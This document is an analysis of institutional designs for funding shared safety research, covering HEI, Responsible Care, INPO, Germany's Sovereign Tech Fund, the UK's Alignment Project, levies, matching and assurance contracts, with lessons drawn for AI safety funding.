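In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. Then they tested whether the results held under other statistical models. The audit found that 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths were missing, but adding them barely changed the estimates. The team reproduced nearly all of the original results, including the 26% figure.

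HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000, although the findings supported limits that would cost HEI's industry sponsors money. In 2009 it published an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society data, which found that the risk of death from heart disease might be much higher than scientists had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

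This is good evidence that the manufacturers didn't control the results. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if both funders wanted the same answer. EPA had based a rule on the Harvard study and stood to gain from its confirmation, so any finding would disappoint one of HEI's two main funders. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals may be as reluctant as those companies to hear that a model is unsafe. In that case, an AI version of HEI would need a third funder, such as a charity, with a say in choosing the board.

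Joint funding also exposes research to politics. The Daily Climate's *EPA plan to dismantle research office raises alarm about politicizing science* reports that EPA has begun to break up its 1,500-person Office of Research and Development, which the Health Effects Institute (HEI) lists among its sponsors. The reorganisation has not visibly ended the joint funding. HEI's *2025 HEI Annual Report* thanks both government and industry for "sustained support", and HEI has a research plan that runs to 2030. But half of HEI's core money depends on EPA, whose leaders change with the president.

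The design itself is easy to copy. HEI Energy, an offshoot that studies oil and gas production, also has one committee select studies and another review them. The AI Safety Fund could do the same, and would regain some of the distance from its sponsors that it lost when Meridian closed. But car makers had a strong reason to accept independent scientists, because EPA was going to regulate exhaust fumes with or without research they trusted. AI companies have a similar reason only where a regulator is ready to act on what the researchers find.

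### Responsible Care and the cost of having no sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme for its members. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that managers had to assess the risks of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and inform the surrounding community, but did not have to adopt any particular technology or reach any particular level of safety.

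*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the environmental performance of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with that of other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that American factories must report by law, adjusted for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies' opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform, even in a powerful programme, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

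*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses several ways such a programme can go wrong. The companies with the worst records may be keenest to join, because they gain most from a respectable label. Once they have joined, companies can reduce their efforts and rely on the label for protection. Companies outside the programme can free-ride, because they also benefit if the industry's reputation improves.

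The comparison shows that membership was a poor sign of good performance, which matters for any consortium whose members advertise that they belong to it. It does not prove that Responsible Care slowed its members down, because companies chose whether to belong to the association, and the members may have had plants that were harder to clean up.

The association later tightened the programme, telling the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the reform. King argues that successful programmes have impartial checks on compliance, a way to revise their rules, and pressure from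 campaigners or the threat of regulation.

The Frontier Model Forum screens applicants for a record of safety work, which should keep out companies that only want the label. It has less protection against a member that does less safety work after joining. Members write their own safety frameworks and do not have to follow the Forum's papers, much as chemical companies wrote their own accident plans.

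### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to judge each plant against standards the industry helped write. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told E&E News that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

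The utilities that oversee INPO also gave it the authority to put pressure on any one of them. The NRC says they took this unusual step because they recognized that one operator's actions affect all the others. The US Price-Anderson Act strengthens their interest in one another's safety by requiring the operators of all other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that the law made the plants one another's insurers and that Three Mile Island made them realize this. Devanney adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it.

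Nuclear safety resembles Varian's weakest-link case. Price-Anderson gives the more careful companies a financial reason to make the least careful one improve, and the insurers give them a way to do it. The NRC can also shut down a plant whose operator resists. Responsible Care put none of this pressure on chemical companies in the 1990s.

INPO's results are harder to measure than Responsible Care's because there are no non-members to compare. The United States has not had another nuclear accident like Three Mile Island, but such accidents are rare anyway. If plants would have averaged one every 40 years without INPO, the chance of having none in the 47 years since 1979 would be about 31%. The NRC was also supervising the plants throughout that period. The NRC chair's praise for INPO is stronger evidence than praise from INPO's own executives, but the two organizations work closely together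 and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

An industry with a strong safety body can also use it to argue for less public oversight. In 2017 the nuclear industry proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments that companies would conduct and report to the regulator, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). The Union opposed the plan. When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

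AI developers would also find INPO difficult to copy because they compete with each other. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a visiting engineer from another utility was not a competitor. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's systems would learn things that Anthropic's rivals want to know, so inspectors would probably have to come from outside the companies. Losing insurance could still serve as the sanction, but only if an AI developer needed insurance to operate.

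Akrites has even less to withhold from a company that ignores its standards. The company might lose its membership tier and early briefings, but it can keep using the same free software.

### Germany pays for maintenance

The Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of Germany's state-owned Sovereign Tech Agency, began investing in open-source software in 2022. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, lists the fund's budget as €11.5 million in 2023 and €17 million in 2024. The 2024 budget was roughly four times what Alpha-Omega granted that year, although it may also have covered the fund's running costs.

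*The Sovereign Tech Fund*, by Groh and Krakenbürger, reports that the fund had invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies by late 2024, an average of at most about €390,000 each. The agency also runs fellowships for maintainers and a programme for finding and fixing flaws.

Companies can apply their own priorities to a fund they pay for, but they have no vote over how Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund spends its money. The fund also has a different remit from many grant-makers. Commons Network's *Sovereign Tech Fund Germany*, written while the fund was starting up, notes that the fund explicitly covers maintenance of existing software and can look for projects in need without waiting for applications. An exhausted volunteer such as Lasse Collin of xz is unlikely to write a good grant proposal, so a fund that relies only on applications will tend to miss people like him.

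The fund's support for Log4j is the clearest case of public money reaching a project that corporate funds had passed over. But it came long after Log4Shell, so it doesn't show that officials are better than companies at spotting danger early. A fairer test would count how many of the fund's investments went to projects in the 2015 or 2022 census that had neither a rich sponsor nor a recent disaster.

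Demand far exceeds the budget. *More than funding*, a news report from late 2024, says that the fund had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million. The fund had invested €23.5 million, about a fifth of that. The report also says that the fund's allocation was due to rise to €29 million in the next federal budget.

Such increases depend on politics. The coalition government that had set up the fund collapsed in November 2024, before it passed the next budget. The agency survived, and in January 2026 GitHub's Felix Reda called it a successful model for a European fund. *Ein Europäischer Sovereign Tech Fund* (Reda 2026) presents the proposal as a way to improve Europe's competitiveness, digital sovereignty and security.

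Patients, bank customers and taxpayers also benefit from safer code, and in the extended five-firm example they received three quarters of the value. A government that pays for their share is not paying the companies' share. GitHub's support for public funding is therefore not necessarily free-riding, even though its owner, Microsoft, depends on open-source software and can afford to pay for it. Public money would replace company money if companies then cut their own budgets, which nobody has measured here.

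Public funding also moves some of the free-riding from companies to countries. A fix that German taxpayers pay for protects French hospitals and American banks just as well. A European fund would spread the cost more fairly, but more governments would have to agree on it.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, combined public, corporate and charitable money in the Alignment Project. It launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences were among the first partners. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to AISI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

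More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought funding. AISI's researchers first checked each proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to carry it out. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers who had helped an applicant could not judge the full application. A separate panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decision. It approved 60 projects, about 7% of the original applicants.

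This separation resembles HEI's but has gaps. According to the same document, certain funders may apply their own scoring methods, and any restrictions on publishing results will depend on the funder and the project. A company could use either to protect itself. HEI's promise to publish everything makes that harder.

OpenAI's contribution raises fewer concerns because applications had closed five months before the grant became public, so applicants could not have tailored their proposals to please OpenAI. That protection will be weaker in any later round, when applicants will know that OpenAI is a funder. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also says that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already vetted.

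Expert advisers can have interests too. UK AISI says Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, will help guide the fund's direction, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the first grants. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment. It is unclear whether the advisers had any part in choosing projects, and a published record of who withdrew from which decision would settle the question.

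The first grants include work that companies had neglected. LawZero is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AISI describes it as safe by design, an approach that Delaney and colleagues had listed as neglected. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and information could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford, are testing a training method that could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

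The fund was also faster than the AI Safety Fund. It announced its grants a little over five months after the application deadline, compared with about ten months for the Forum's second round.

Continuing the funding has proved harder. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

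Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of the team that ran the fund left to start a non-profit called Resolution. They say that an independent organisation can speak more loudly if it finds that alignment is too difficult, and that safety research inside AI laboratories has narrowed to too few approaches. Their departure may have contributed to the change of plan, but AISI has not explained the change.

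In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the charity Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, over four times the £27 million that the whole coalition raised for the Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on hiring progress and computing needs. A donor this large doesn't have to worry about free-riders. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so the work could end if it changed its mind. One funder's withdrawal is less likely to end a project that has sixteen partners.

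Mixed funding can shrink a government's own contribution. *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* models voters who decide both how much tax to spend on a public good and whether to allow private gifts. Allowing gifts can reduce total funding, because voters who expect donors to pay may choose a lower tax. Most voters in the model still favour allowing them. The Alignment Project's total grew by £12 million after new partners joined, but we would need AISI's later budgets to tell whether ministers spent less as a result.

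### Dues, levies and matching

A consortium could charge every member the same share of its revenue, so that none has to reveal how much it values the work. If companies with a combined revenue of $1.5 trillion wanted to raise $150 million a year, each would pay 0.01%. A company with $100 billion in revenue would owe $10 million, and one with $50 million would owe $5,000. OpenSSF already does something similar for its General members, whose dues rise with their number of employees.

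Revenue is only a rough guide to how much a company depends on shared software. In the five-firm example, suppose A has a quarter of the group's revenue and B has half. Each firm wants the budget to grow until its share of one more dollar equals what that dollar returns to it. That budget is $32 million for A, which depends heavily on the software, and $8 million for B. The two would argue about the budget every year, and B could leave. A company owes dues only while it is a member, so dues work best with a long contract that companies sign soon after a disaster.

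A compulsory levy prevents companies from withdrawing their funding. A legislature could charge every large user of open-source software, or every developer of frontier AI models, and give the money to an independent fund. The US Price-Anderson Act is a partial precedent. It requires all nuclear operators to share the cost of one operator's accident, but it collects the money only after the damage, whereas a levy for safety work would collect it beforehand.

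A levy that raised less than the $8 million firm A already spends would add nothing, just as a small pool would. A levy of $64 million, the best total for society, would benefit the public greatly, but it would cut the firms' combined net gain from $25.3 million to $2.5 million, so they would lobby hard against it. The firms would also demand seats on the board in return for paying, and if the legislature gave in, the compulsory fund would have the same problem of capture as a voluntary one.

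Matching would do more than a flat grant to prevent crowding out. A flat government grant of $8 million to the five firms' fund would only replace what firm A pays. If the government instead adds one dollar for each dollar that companies give, each of A's dollars buys two dollars of work, and A keeps paying until the total reaches $16 million. The government spends $8 million in both cases, but matching buys twice as much protection.

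To reach $64 million, the government would have to add $7 for every dollar from firm A, or $56 million. Firms B to E would still pay nothing. The exact result depends on the formula, and a real company might respond to a match by giving less. It might also relabel existing work to collect the public money.

Another danger of matching is that a sponsor that chooses which project to support also chooses where public money goes. HEI avoids this by pooling both sides' money before its scientists choose projects. Its balanced funding can still break down, since each side may hesitate to pay if the other stops.

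### Pledges that bind only if enough arrive

Some companies hold back because they fear their money will be wasted on a project that never raises enough. An assurance contract addresses this fear by making each pledge binding only if the total reaches a target by a set date. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. But a company may still refuse to pledge in the hope that others will reach the target without it.

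Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, added a bonus for pledging, which the organiser pays to everyone who signed if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of someone who would pay $80 towards a public good worth $100 to them. If the contract succeeds, they gain $20, and if it fails, they collect the bonus. As long as the contract can't succeed without them, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning that they do better to sign whatever they expect the others to do.

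Laboratory experiments support the idea. In *Making Markets Work Better*, Tabarrok reports that Cason and Zubrickas (2017) found such contracts increased the supply of public goods. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) tested ways to raise money from individuals in the laboratory and in a small field trial. Tabarrok, who has since run experiments with Cason and Zubrickas, wrote in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026) that "they work!" But individuals playing for small sums are very different from rival companies, which have lawyers and have reputations to protect.

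OpenSSF's Mobilization Plan drew about $30 million in pledges towards a cost of about $150 million. Under an ordinary assurance contract with a single target, the pledges would have fallen short and nobody would have owed anything. That looks worse than what happened, because companies did pay for parts of the plan.

A contract with several targets would have suited the plan better. The plan's first-year budgets for code audits, safer package managers and an emergency response team add up to $21.9 million. If the first target had been $22 million for those three, the $30 million pledged would have met it, and the companies would have had to pay. The contract would also have had to specify how much of each pledge was cash, and the companies could have placed the money with a third party until the deadline. OpenSSF would then have known in 2022 what it could spend. It might still have raised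 less than $30 million, since some companies would probably have pledged less if their pledges had been binding.

The organiser could add Tabarrok's bonus, set at 10% of each pledge, to the single $150 million target. It would then owe the companies $3 million if the plan failed with $30 million pledged, and almost $15 million if it failed with $149 million pledged. The Linux Foundation could hardly take that risk with its members' dues, so a charity or government would have to guarantee the bonus. The bonus is meant to attract enough pledges that nobody has to pay it.

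That becomes less likely as the number of companies grows. Executives from 37 companies attended the plan's launch. If all 37 had to pledge equal shares, each would owe about $4.1 million, and the contract would fail if even one refused. If each company independently has a 95% chance of valuing the plan at more than its share, the chance that all 37 do is 0.95³⁷, or about 15%. The organiser could instead require only 30 of the 37 to sign, at $5 million each, but then a company that expects 30 others to sign would do better to stay out.

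*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument. The contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to find many people who all value the good above a known minimum. A safety consortium would probably do better with staged targets, no bonus, and a small group of companies that clearly depend on the work.

An assurance contract could also slow the loss of interest after a crisis, if it covers enough years. The Core Infrastructure Initiative's first pledges lasted three years. Ten-year pledges that took effect only if ten companies signed would have lasted until 2024, through Log4Shell and the discovery of the xz backdoor.

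A fund can combine these designs. A levy or match could supply the money, scientists whom the payers did not appoint could choose the research, and staff could look for neglected projects. The ratings in the table are judgements, and those for the payment rules rest mainly on theory.

| Design | Free-riding | Agenda capture | Neglect | Crowding out | Loss of interest after a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
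| Joint funding, separate scientists (HEI) | Some help | Strong | Some help | Unclear | Strong, but exposed to politics |
| Membership without sanctions (early Responsible Care) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unclear | Weak: the programme lasted, but members lagged |
| Membership with sanctions (INPO) | Strong | Weak: the industry oversees it | Strong: inspects every plant | Weak: industry sought to replace public inspections | Strong |
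| Public agency (Sovereign Tech Agency) | Weak: companies need not pay | Strong against companies, not against governments | Strong: can seek out projects | Unclear | Some help, if budgets continue |
| Government-led pool (Alignment Project) | Some help | Some help: funders may add their own scoring | Strong in its first round | Unclear | Weak so far |
| Dues by revenue | Some help: companies can leave | None | None | Weak, unless dues exceed earlier spending | Some help, with long contracts |
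| Compulsory levy | Strong | None | None | Weak, unless the levy exceeds earlier spending | Strong while the law lasts |
| Matching | Some help: raises the total, not the number who pay | None | None | Strong | Weak |
| Assurance contract | Some help, in small groups | None | None | Weak | Some help, with long pledges |
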